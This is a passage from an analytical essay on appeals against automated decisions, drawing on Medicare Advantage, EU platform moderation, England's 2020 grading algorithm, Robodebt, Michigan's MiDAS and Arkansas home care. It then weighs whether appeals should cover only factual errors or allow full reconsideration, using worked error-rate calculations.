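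KFF offers another possible explanation. If an insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals might therefore prefer to grant them all. But the same insurers face the same reviewer over long-term hospital care, and they reversed only 36% of those denials. Cost may explain some of the difference, since an average long-term hospital stay costs traditional Medicare $43,000, compared with $16,000 for a nursing stay.

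### Appeals against social media platforms

Users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since the EU's Digital Services Act took effect, and platforms have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* uses the platforms' own reports to calculate a reversal rate of 39.1% across 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025. TikTok reversed 46.2%, YouTube 9.6% and the online shop SHEIN 93.5%.

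The reversal rate can differ greatly from the actual error rate, though Maynard calls it the closest thing available to a "self-graded error rate". Global Dating Insights, a trade news site, reports that when TikTok checked its automated moderation decisions, it confirmed 97.6% of them as correct. The two TikTok figures cover different sets of decisions, but both could be true of the same set. Suppose TikTok removes 1,000 posts and 24 of the removals are wrong. If users appeal 20 of the wrong removals and 23 of the correct ones, and TikTok decides every appeal correctly, it will reverse 20 of the 43 removals appealed, or 47%.

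YouTube's low rate is just as hard to interpret. The company suspended users about 1.5 million times in those six months for making plainly unfounded complaints. The low reversal rate could come from a fair process that received many baseless complaints, or from one that wrongly dismissed valid complaints.

The independent bodies that hear users' disputes with platforms overturned 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, by the European Commission's count. Their more recent figures depend heavily on what happens when a platform does not send the disputed post. In that situation, one of the largest of these bodies can decide for the user by default. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives these results for the year to March 2026:

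| Decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned after seeing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after seeing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Decided for the user by default | 7,378 | 72% |

The centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases in which its staff saw the content. Including the defaults would raise the figure to 88%, although nobody had judged the merits of those cases. Most of the defaults were about suspended accounts, and the centre overturned only 35% of the few suspensions it could examine.

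Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that User Rights, a Berlin body, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the cases it completed in 2025. They work for User Rights and for Tremau, which sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's success. But they also report that missing information determined the outcome in 66% of the cases in which a platform should have supplied restricted content. Even a user who wins may see no change. TikTok handled content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, while Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did so in about 13%.

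### England's exam grades in 2020

Some automated systems fail so badly that governments or courts examine the whole decision method. Those investigations can show which problems appeals would have fixed and which would have remained.

In 2020 the British government cancelled England's school exams because of the pandemic. Teachers sent in the grade they expected each student to get and ranked the students in each subject. For all but small classes, a model designed by the exams regulator, Ofqual, relied on the ranking and not on the teachers' grades. It used the school's results from previous years, adjusted for the current students' earlier attainment, to set how many of each grade the school would receive. Exam boards then gave out those grades in rank order. When students received their A-level results on 13 August, about 39% of the grades, roughly 280,000, were lower than their teachers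 had proposed.

The fault lay mainly in the rule, which made a student's grade depend on how other people at her school had done. If nobody there had recently earned the top grade, the best student in the year could easily miss it too. The software worked as Ofqual intended, and most of the data were probably accurate. Ofqual had a serious reason for using a model, since teachers' grades were generous. When it accepted them instead, the share of A-level grades at A or above rose to about 38%, from 25% the year before.

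Students could not appeal for themselves. A school could appeal if it had sent the wrong data or the exam board had made a mistake. A week before the results, Ofqual also let schools argue that their past results were a poor guide to that year's grades, for example because a single-sex school had started admitting everyone. Nobody could challenge a teacher's ranking. An appeal limited to facts could have corrected the order of two students whom a school had listed the wrong way round, but it could not have helped a strong student at a school with weak past results.

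Ministers promised that students could also appeal using their mock exam results. Ofqual published the conditions for these appeals on 15 August and withdrew them within hours. Two days later it gave every student the teacher's grade or the model's, whichever was higher. In 2021 the Office for Statistics Regulation concluded that it would have been extremely difficult for any model-based approach to win public confidence.

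### Robodebt in Australia

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019, a government scheme that became known as Robodebt tried to recover overpayments by comparing the earnings people had reported with their tax records. Those records held only totals for longer periods, so the software spread the totals evenly across the fortnights.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in six months, loses her job, and spends the next six months on benefits. If the tax record shows only her total for the year, averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. She truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the system treats A$1,000 a fortnight as undeclared income and sends her a debt notice.

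Her annual income was correct and the software divided it correctly, but the rule was at fault because it turned a true total into a false figure for each fortnight. An appeal limited to facts could therefore have cancelled her debt if she could show when she had earned the money. But many people had to find payslips or bank statements from years earlier, and such an appeal would not have helped those who paid because they assumed the government was right. It would also have wrongly left her to prove what she earned in each fortnight, when the government had no evidence of those amounts.

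In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people under Robodebt. A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report.

### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013, partly to detect fraudulent claims. When a claim conflicted with an employer's records, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she did not reply within ten days, or gave an answer that the software flagged as suspicious, it could decide that she had committed fraud without staff reviewing the case. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

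The agency later rechecked its fraud findings from the first two years. Software alone had made 40,195 of them, and 85% of those were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. Because the recheck did not depend on who had appealed, these percentages are much closer to true error rates than the figures for Medicare Advantage or the platforms. The lower rate for cases involving staff may mean that staff caught some mistakes, but the two groups may also have contained different kinds of cases.

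Both the data and the rules were faulty. Some records were wrong, and MiDAS could also spread an employee's pay evenly over three months, which produced false weekly earnings much as Robodebt did. The most damaging rule treated a discrepancy or a missing reply as evidence of dishonesty. An appeal that only compared records could have corrected a claimant's earnings. But a claimant who had misunderstood a question might have been overpaid without committing fraud. Whether she meant to deceive the agency is a question of fact, though someone has to hear her explanation to answer it properly.

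Many people never had a useful chance to appeal. The agency sent questionnaires and notices to online accounts that former claimants no longer checked. Some learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refund, after the appeal deadline had passed. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

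### Home care in Arkansas

In Arkansas's programme for disabled and older people, nurses used to decide how many hours of help each person needed at home. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to a long assessment and gave each group a set number of hours. Nearly half of the programme's roughly 8,000 clients lost hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help getting out of bed, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

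This system had faults of all three kinds. Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer, described an assessor who recorded that an amputee had no foot problems because he had no foot. A factual appeal could have corrected that answer if the reviewer accepted that a literally true entry can mislead.

The litigation revealed that the software also contained coding errors. A supplier had installed a version of the algorithm that did not account properly for diabetes, and another error caused the software to handle cerebral palsy incorrectly. As a result, hundreds of people were given the wrong number of hours, usually too few. Correcting a client's file would not have helped, because the file already showed the right diagnosis. These clients needed a malfunction review, but they could not have known to ask for one without seeing how the software worked.

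Even when coded correctly, the algorithm used only some of the answers, and nobody was allowed to add hours for a need it ignored. A client who objected to this needed full reconsideration or a different rule. In May 2018 a state judge, Wendell Griffen, struck down the rule because Arkansas had not properly notified the public before adopting it. His ruling stopped the state from using the algorithm but did not decide how many hours any client needed.

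### Learning from repeated appeals

Several reversals with the same cause can reveal a fault in the system, while a single one can look like bad luck. Suppose that in 60 of the landlord's 80 reversals, the applicant produced a letter showing that an investigation had cleared her of a violation. That would be good evidence that the system doesn't take account of the results of investigations. The landlord could then look for other cleared applicants among the 900 refusals that nobody appealed, and reopen their cases without waiting for them to complain.

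Finding the cause of one wrong decision can reveal a fault that affects others. While preparing a file for the 2022 audit, a Medicare Advantage insurer found that it had refused to pay a $108 physiotherapy bill because its software had picked the wrong tax number for the provider. This made the provider appear to be outside the insurer's network. The insurer told HHS OIG that the same fault might have affected 163 other payment requests. Paying the bill alone would have closed the case without revealing the wider problem.

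An organisation may have good reasons not to check whether the same rule affected people who didn't appeal. If the landlord's search found another 150 applicants who had been refused a flat because of cleared violations, changing the rule could mean accepting 210 people instead of 60. Reversing only the appealed refusals is cheaper, and the high reversal rate makes the appeal procedure look generous.

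Robodebt continued for more than two years after a tribunal member had identified its main fault. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions on benefits, and the government did not appeal to the next level, where decisions were public. It went on averaging other people's income. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and the government withdrew the debt before a judge could rule on the method. It did not concede that averaging was unlawful until that November, in a case brought by Deanna Amato.

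Masterton and the people who won at the tribunal got what they had asked for, and it would be unfair to expect them to refuse it for the sake of strangers. The organisation or the tribunal has to be responsible for looking beyond the individual case. The royal commission recommended that the tribunal publish first-level decisions with wider significance and that the government have a system for identifying them.

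Outside bodies can find patterns too. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with platforms in 70% of cases about posts reported as hate speech that the platforms had left up, and in 65% of cases about posts they had removed under their rules on restricted goods. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms should use such trends to adjust their automated thresholds and train their moderators. This is sensible, but users and campaign groups choose which posts to dispute, so the percentages can help platforms decide what to check but don't measure how common mistakes are.

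Finding any pattern requires recording more than whether each appeal succeeded. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* recommends that the government regularly collect data on each request, including the type of care and the contractor. The agency that runs Medicare neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation. For appeals, the most useful addition would be the reason for each reversal: a wrong input, a software fault, new evidence, a different judgement, or a wish to avoid a dispute.

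## Should appeals be limited to factual errors?

Hardly anyone disputes that people should be able to correct wrong data about themselves, but there is disagreement over whether appeals should go further. If appeals were strictly limited to factual errors, the rental applicant could have the stranger's violation removed and her score recalculated, but she could not ask anyone to consider her stay in hospital.

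An organisation can defend limiting appeals to factual errors if it shows that reopening the judgement in individual cases makes decisions worse overall or less fair, or costs more than it is worth. It does not have to claim that its system is perfect.

### The case for the limit

Suppose a formula takes 15 points off everyone's score for a violation. If one reviewer would reduce the deduction to 10 and another would keep it at 15, two people with identical files can get different results depending on who hears their appeals. *Gender Bias and Property Taxes* (2024) describes something like this in Dallas County, Texas, where homeowners can protest the official valuations of their homes. Women saved about 12% less when a woman chaired the panel. The reductions women won differed by about 33% between all-female and all-male panels, while men's results did not vary systematically with the panel's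 gender.

But two people with the same file may differ in a relevant way. If an investigation cleared only one of them, a system that treats them identically ignores that difference. Defenders of the limit can answer that everyone differs in some way, and that reviewers who may consider anything will consider different things for different people. This is a real danger, and Stewart counts an appeal with no criteria for success as a failed one. But a landlord can reduce it without removing the reviewer's discretion. If a reviewer decides that a rejected report should count for nothing, the landlord can apply that ruling to later applicants too.

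The override studies give good support to the claim that a tested model is more accurate than its reviewers. There is also evidence from property tax in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The county taxes homes according to its own estimates of their value. Until 2018 it used a simple statistical model for each township, and staff made extensive, undocumented adjustments by hand. The estimates were too high for cheap homes relative to expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes paid tax at a higher rate. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) found that after the county switched to a machine-learning model with better data, the average error in Chicago fell from 40% to 28% and about half of the bias against cheap homes disappeared.

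The same model worked much less well in the county's southern suburbs. Prices in the cheapest neighbourhoods there had nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022, and then stalled. The model valued homes at roughly the level prices had reached, so its 2023 valuations were too high where prices had been rising fastest. A homeowner there could have had a valuation that was too high even if every fact in her file was correct.

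When a reviewer knows nothing the model doesn't, the remedy for an outdated model seems to be new data, because the reviewer's guess about house prices might be even worse. But the accuracy argument only works for a model that somebody has tested recently on people like the appellant, and the CFPB could find no independent public tests of tenant scores. The argument also has little bearing on an appellant who brings a decisive new fact, like the man with the broken leg.

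### Mathews and the cost of checking

The argument from cost usually starts from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which set out the test American courts use to weigh the cost of extra procedure against its benefits. A state agency had concluded from medical reports that Eldridge, a disabled worker, had recovered, and his benefits were due to stop. The Court rejected his argument that he was entitled to a hearing first.

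Several parts of the judges' reasoning could support limiting appeals to factual errors. They thought that a medical decision was easier to document than a welfare decision, which may depend on whether a witness is telling the truth. They wanted procedures to fit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", and they warned that the money for extra hearings might come "out of the pockets of the deserving". A landlord could make a similar argument, since it takes minutes to see that a lease has somebody else's name on it, but people could argue for hours about how much an old violation should count.

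*Mathews* is nevertheless a poor authority for limiting appeals to factual errors. Eldridge already had a right to have the agency reconsider his case de novo, and then to a hearing if he lost again. The dispute was about whether the hearing had to come before the payments stopped. The figures in the opinion also suggest that full reconsideration need not be slow or elaborate. About three-quarters of the reversals came when the agency reconsidered its own decision, which typically took two months, compared with ten or eleven for a hearing. Some of those reversals probably reflected new medical evidence rather than mistakes in the original decision, because claimants could add to their files at any stage.

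Factual questions are not always quick to settle, either. Finding out whether Robbin Ward had agreed to let his daughter use his name took a jury trial. By contrast, a reviewer could read a hospital letter and compare its dates with those of two violations in five minutes. A limit meant to reduce the work of reviewing appeals should therefore depend on how hard the evidence is to assess, which is only loosely related to whether the complaint is about a wrong input.

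### Who uses an open-ended appeal

Cook County also shows who benefits when people can challenge a judgement as well as the data behind it. Homeowners there can appeal against the valuation itself, first to the assessor and then to a separate board. Liu found that owners appealed to the assessor over about 13% of homes a year, and that half of those homes ended up with a lower value. If one home was valued at about 2.7 times another, its owner was 6.5 percentage points more likely to appeal and, after appealing, 23 points more likely to win. In neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents, owners appealed less often and were less likely to hire a professional, although those who appealed won somewhat larger reductions.

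When one owner's tax bill falls, others make up the difference. The county treasurer, Pappas (2025), estimated in *A Broken Property Tax Appeals System* that appeals had moved nearly $2 billion in tax from businesses to homeowners in three years. The Real Deal's *Commercial tax appeals shift burden to Chicago homeowners* (2025) reports from the same study that businesses appealed 64% of the time and homeowners 27%. Bills rose by about 5% in high-income areas and by about 10% in low-income areas where most residents were minorities.

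This is strong evidence that an open-ended appeal can favour people with money and advisers, but it does not show that appeals cancel out the benefits of a better model. Liu tested that directly and found that the new model's improvement for cheaper homes in Chicago was the same size after both rounds of appeals as before them. Appeals reduced the valuations of the homes in that sample by only 1.2% on average. The large shift in the treasurer's study was between businesses and homes, which Liu did not examine.

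Limiting appeals to factual errors would not remove the advantage of good advice, since somebody still has to obtain the court file and write the letter. A well-advised applicant may also manage to present a complaint about judgement as one about facts, which an applicant without advice might not think to do. Helping people to appeal, and applying a successful argument to everyone it fits, would deal with the inequality more directly.

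### The case against the limit

A model can be wrong about somebody even when every input is right, and a factual appeal cannot help that person. The best defence of limiting appeals to factual errors is that such a fault usually affects many people, so an audit or a group lawsuit should address it. Liu mentions a suit against the tenant-screening company SafeRent, in which a court approved a settlement in November 2024. An outside body must now validate any new screening score before SafeRent uses it, a requirement that no single applicant's appeal to a landlord could have imposed.

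Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) supports part of this reply. Citron wants independent experts to invent cases with known answers, and agencies to run them through their software before launch and after every policy change. Such testing is cheaper than discovering the same faults one appeal at a time.

Audits have limits too, because they don't decide individual cases and can be badly timed. In Cook County's southern suburbs, the bias against cheap homes shrank by nearly a fifth while the county's valuations stayed the same, because prices changed. Liu therefore recommends timing audits by changes in the market rather than by the calendar. A state may also choose not to require audits. Colorado's legislators dropped impact assessments in the same Act that introduced human review, and a state that did this while limiting appeals to factual errors would leave very few people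 checking the judgement.

Citron's criticism of the *Mathews* test also supports individual appeals. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court declined to require full hearings for suspended pupils, partly because schools would have to pay for one at every future suspension. Software is different because an expert needs to find a fault only once. Suppose it costs $20,000 to discover why a landlord's system mishandles certain applicants, and each wrongful refusal does $1,000 of harm. The investigation costs twenty times what is at stake in one appeal, but only a fifth of the harm it prevents if the fault would otherwise affect 100 people. This argument depends on somebody fixing the system afterwards, which did not happen for years with Robodebt.

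So audits and appeals work better together. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) argue that regulators should be able to test scoring systems and that individuals should be able to challenge decisions based on scores that put them in the wrong category.

### Evidence the system never had

Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating. Suppose software has flagged her essay as machine-written. The software analysed the right essay, so there is no wrong input to correct. But she has her early drafts, her handwritten notes and a version history showing the text grow over three weeks. A strict limit to factual errors would prevent her from using this evidence, although most teachers would want to see it before failing her.

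Designers can give a system more inputs, but they cannot foresee every relevant circumstance. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) points out that most rules learned from data have fixed inputs, so they cannot use a feature that was absent from the training data. It argues that decision makers should take appropriate care to rule out that the person they are judging is an exception. Citron goes further for public agencies, arguing that they should not automate policies that let people plead extenuating circumstances that software cannot anticipate.

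A defender of the limit might answer that unusual stories will sway reviewers too easily. That risk justifies demanding evidence and asking how it bears on the result, but it doesn't justify refusing to look at a version history. The need to consider such evidence is probably the most convincing argument against a strict limit, but it doesn't require full reconsideration, because the reviewer can consider the new fact without reconsidering the rest of the score.

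### Whether people are owed an individual decision

Some people object to limiting appeals to factual errors even if the limit would produce fewer mistakes. They think it is wrong to refuse an applicant a home because of how people with similar records behaved, unless someone has first considered her own circumstances.

Some psychological evidence supports this. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged a decision fairer if they had been able to speak, even when they spoke too late to change it. In their own survey, job seekers valued an appeal no more when mistakes were common, which is consistent with that research. The same job seekers preferred an appeal to a bias audit, so an employer that replaces appeals with audits takes away something applicants want.

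Wanting an individual decision does not establish a right to one. A human reviewer also generalises. If she accepts the applicant because people usually settle down after a long illness, she is relying on a pattern in other people's lives, one that is probably less well tested than the formula's. Perhaps people are instead owed a decision that takes account of what is relevant about them. A reviewer who considers new evidence meets most of that demand. Organisations should not conclude from the research that they can satisfy people with a hearing that never changes a decision.

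### The landlord as judge of the formula

The landlord chose the 15-point deduction and the threshold of 60, and both choices are final if appeals cover only the data. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that the possibility of appeal leads people to make better decisions in the first place, because they want to avoid reversal. This may cost little, since a decision maker who expects an appeal can prevent it by deciding well. A landlord who faces appeals only over data has a reason to keep accurate records, but no similar reason to find out whether old violations predict anything.

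Appeals can also make designers less careful, because they may expect reviewers to catch mistakes. The threat of reversal has no effect on the software itself, so it encourages care only if reversals have bad consequences for the software's owner.

One better reply is that a private landlord is entitled to choose any lawful policy, even a crude one. Another is that the reviewer in a full reconsideration usually works for the same landlord, so a wider appeal may still leave the landlord judging its own method. The worry about self-judging is therefore a better argument for an outside ombudsman or regulator than for a wider internal appeal.

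### Counting the errors

A calculation shows what the disagreement about accuracy depends on. Suppose a landlord refuses 1,000 people and all of them appeal. Of the refusals, 920 are sound, 50 are wrong because of bad data, and 30 are wrong because of bad judgement.

If factual correction works perfectly, it repairs 50 errors and leaves 30. Suppose full reconsideration repairs all 80, but reviewers also wrongly reverse 5% of the sound refusals. That adds 46 new errors:

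80 − (0.05 × 920) = 80 − 46 = 34

The net gain is 34, compared with 50 for correction alone. Reviewers who catch every mistake and get 95% of the sound cases right still do worse than a clerk who only fixes data. Once the data are correct, only 30 of the remaining 950 refusals are wrong, so the 46 errors that reviewers make on the other 920 outnumber the mistakes they fix.

If f is the share of sound refusals that reviewers wrongly reverse, the two kinds of appeal are equal when

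80 − 920f = 50, so f = 30 / 920, or about 3.3%.

Full reconsideration does better than correction only below that rate. None of the override studies measured the rate for appeals, so nobody can say in general whether reviewers fall above or below it. The comparison also depends a good deal on the assumptions. The gains below assume that reviewers wrongly reverse 5% of the sound refusals that reach them.

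| Assumption | Net gain from correction | Net gain from full reconsideration | Wrongful reversal rate at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50 | 34 | 3.3% |
| A wrongful refusal is twice as bad as a wrongful acceptance | 100 | 114 | 6.5% |
| Both kinds of appeal repair 30 of the 50 data errors, and reviewers repair 15 of the 30 judgement errors | 30 | −1 | 1.6% |
| A random 10% of people appeal | 5 | 3.4 | 3.3% |
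| 80% of the wrongly refused and 10% of the others appeal | 40 | 59.4 | 26% |

The original example counts wrongly accepting a tenant as just as bad as wrongly refusing one. At a 5% rate of wrongful reversals, full reconsideration does less harm than correcting only factual errors once a wrongful refusal is about one and a half times as bad as a wrongful acceptance. It could easily be that much worse when someone could lose her home or income. Justice Brennan noted in his *Mathews* dissent that after Eldridge's benefits stopped, his family lost their house to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and had to sleep in one bed. Back payments after a successful appeal would not have undone all of that. For a store card, the harms may be roughly equal, or the wrongful acceptance may be worse.

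Real correction procedures miss errors, as the credit bureaus do, and sometimes delete true entries. Reviewers also miss some errors of judgement. In the third row, full reconsideration is no better than a clerk at finding wrong data, and it does slight harm overall. If reviewers could question witnesses and so corrected ten more of the data errors, the break-even rate would rise from 1.6% to 2.7%. An organisation should therefore find out how many mistakes its reviewers catch before assuming that wider powers will help.

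A lower appeal rate affects the comparison only if people who were rightly refused and people who were wrongly refused appeal at different rates. The effect is very large if the wrongly refused appeal more often. In the last row, they are eight times as likely to appeal, so the break-even rate is eight times as high.

### Whether the right people appeal

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues for appeals on the grounds that people who lose a case often know whether the decision was mistaken. If they are the ones who start appeals, the legal system can use what they know and rehear only some of the cases. This may reduce mistakes more cheaply than making every first decision more careful. It also explains why the law lets the losing party start an appeal instead of leaving the higher court to pick cases.

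Edward Schwartz's *A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* questioned the idea that only people with good cases appeal. Shavell's (1996) *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* describes the dispute as being about whether appeal judges would infer anything from the fact that somebody had appealed. Shavell had assumed that they would look only at what happened at the trial.

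If reviewers of automated decisions learn that most people who appeal were wrongly refused, and start to treat an appeal itself as evidence of a wrong refusal, they will grant more appeals. People with weak cases will notice, and more of them will appeal. An appeal will then no longer be good evidence that the refusal was wrong. Reviewers can avoid this by deciding on the documents and giving no weight to the fact that the person appealed.

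Selection probably works better for some complaints than others. An applicant knows that she never lived at an address, or that she was in hospital in March. She is much less likely to know whether 15 points is the right deduction for people like her, and nearly everyone who loses points will think the deduction is too large. Shavell's argument therefore supports appeals based on facts that the appellant knows and the system lacks, even if those facts don't correct any of the system's inputs. It gives less support to appeals that only dispute the weights.

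The Medicare Advantage audit fits the idea that people with good cases appeal more often, but in Cook County money and advice also affected who appealed. A free online form that takes two minutes may attract many people with nothing new to say. The last row of the table is plausible for a well-designed appeal, but an organisation cannot assume it will hold.

### A factual route for everyone and a wider one for some

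A common compromise is to correct factual errors and re-run the decision for everyone, but to reserve full reconsideration for grave or unusual cases. Reconsideration can be justified in grave cases because a wrongful refusal does more harm, so it is worth accepting more wrongful reversals to prevent one. It can also be justified in unusual cases because the system is more likely to have made a mistake.

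Suppose the landlord has corrected the 50 data errors, and 950 people remain refused. A screening step then admits 27 of the 30 who were wrongly judged, along with 90 of the 920 others. If reviewers repair all 27 and wrongly reverse 5% of the 90, the total gain is

50 + 27 − 4.5 = 72.5

which is much better than either 50 or 34. It is also cheaper. At $80 a review, reconsidering all 950 would cost $76,000, or about $2,500 for each mistake repaired. Reconsidering 117 would cost $9,360, or about $350 for each.

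The gain from full reconsideration depends on how well the screening picks out wrong refusals, but the screening does not have to be especially good. If the landlord admitted a random tenth of the 950 cases, reviewers would correct about 3 mistakes and make 4 or 5 new ones. Suppose reviewers correct every mistake they see and wrongly reverse 5% of sound refusals. They would then correct as many mistakes as they make if one in 21 of the admitted cases had been wrongly refused. About one in 32 of all 950 cases was wrongly refused, so the admitted cases need only a somewhat higher share of mistakes.

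A legislature can list the grave cases in advance, such as losing a home, a job or a benefit that somebody lives on. Everyone in those cases should get the wider review on request, because asking them to prove that they are also unusual would defeat the purpose of the list. The list will fit some borderline cases badly. For example, being refused one flat among many similar ones is a housing decision, but it may do less harm than losing a car loan needed to get to work.

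Requiring applicants to name a specific fact that the system did not use, and explain how it could change the result, would be a better test than whether their case is unusual. Nobody can list the unusual cases, and well-advised applicants could simply describe theirs that way. The requirement fits well with Huang and Grote's standard for starting a review, which is a serious possibility of error. The appeal form should include a plain question for everybody, such as "Is there anything important about your situation that our information leaves out?", so that an applicant would not need a lawyer to tell her that her hospital stay might matter. Reviewers should also look at a random sample of the appeals that failed the test, because a landlord could otherwise avoid every wider review by finding nothing serious in any appeal.

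This compromise works much better than a limit to factual errors in the cases of the cleared violation and the hospital stay, but it does little for someone whose only complaint is that a 15-point deduction is too harsh for everybody. If the refusal of one flat does not count as grave, the applicant gets a corrected score of 55 but no reconsideration. That is defensible if someone who can change the formula reviews the deduction and reopens past refusals when it proves too high. The landlord can re-run a thousand old applications with a lower deduction in an afternoon, without hearings, but few laws now in force or about to take effect would clearly require this.
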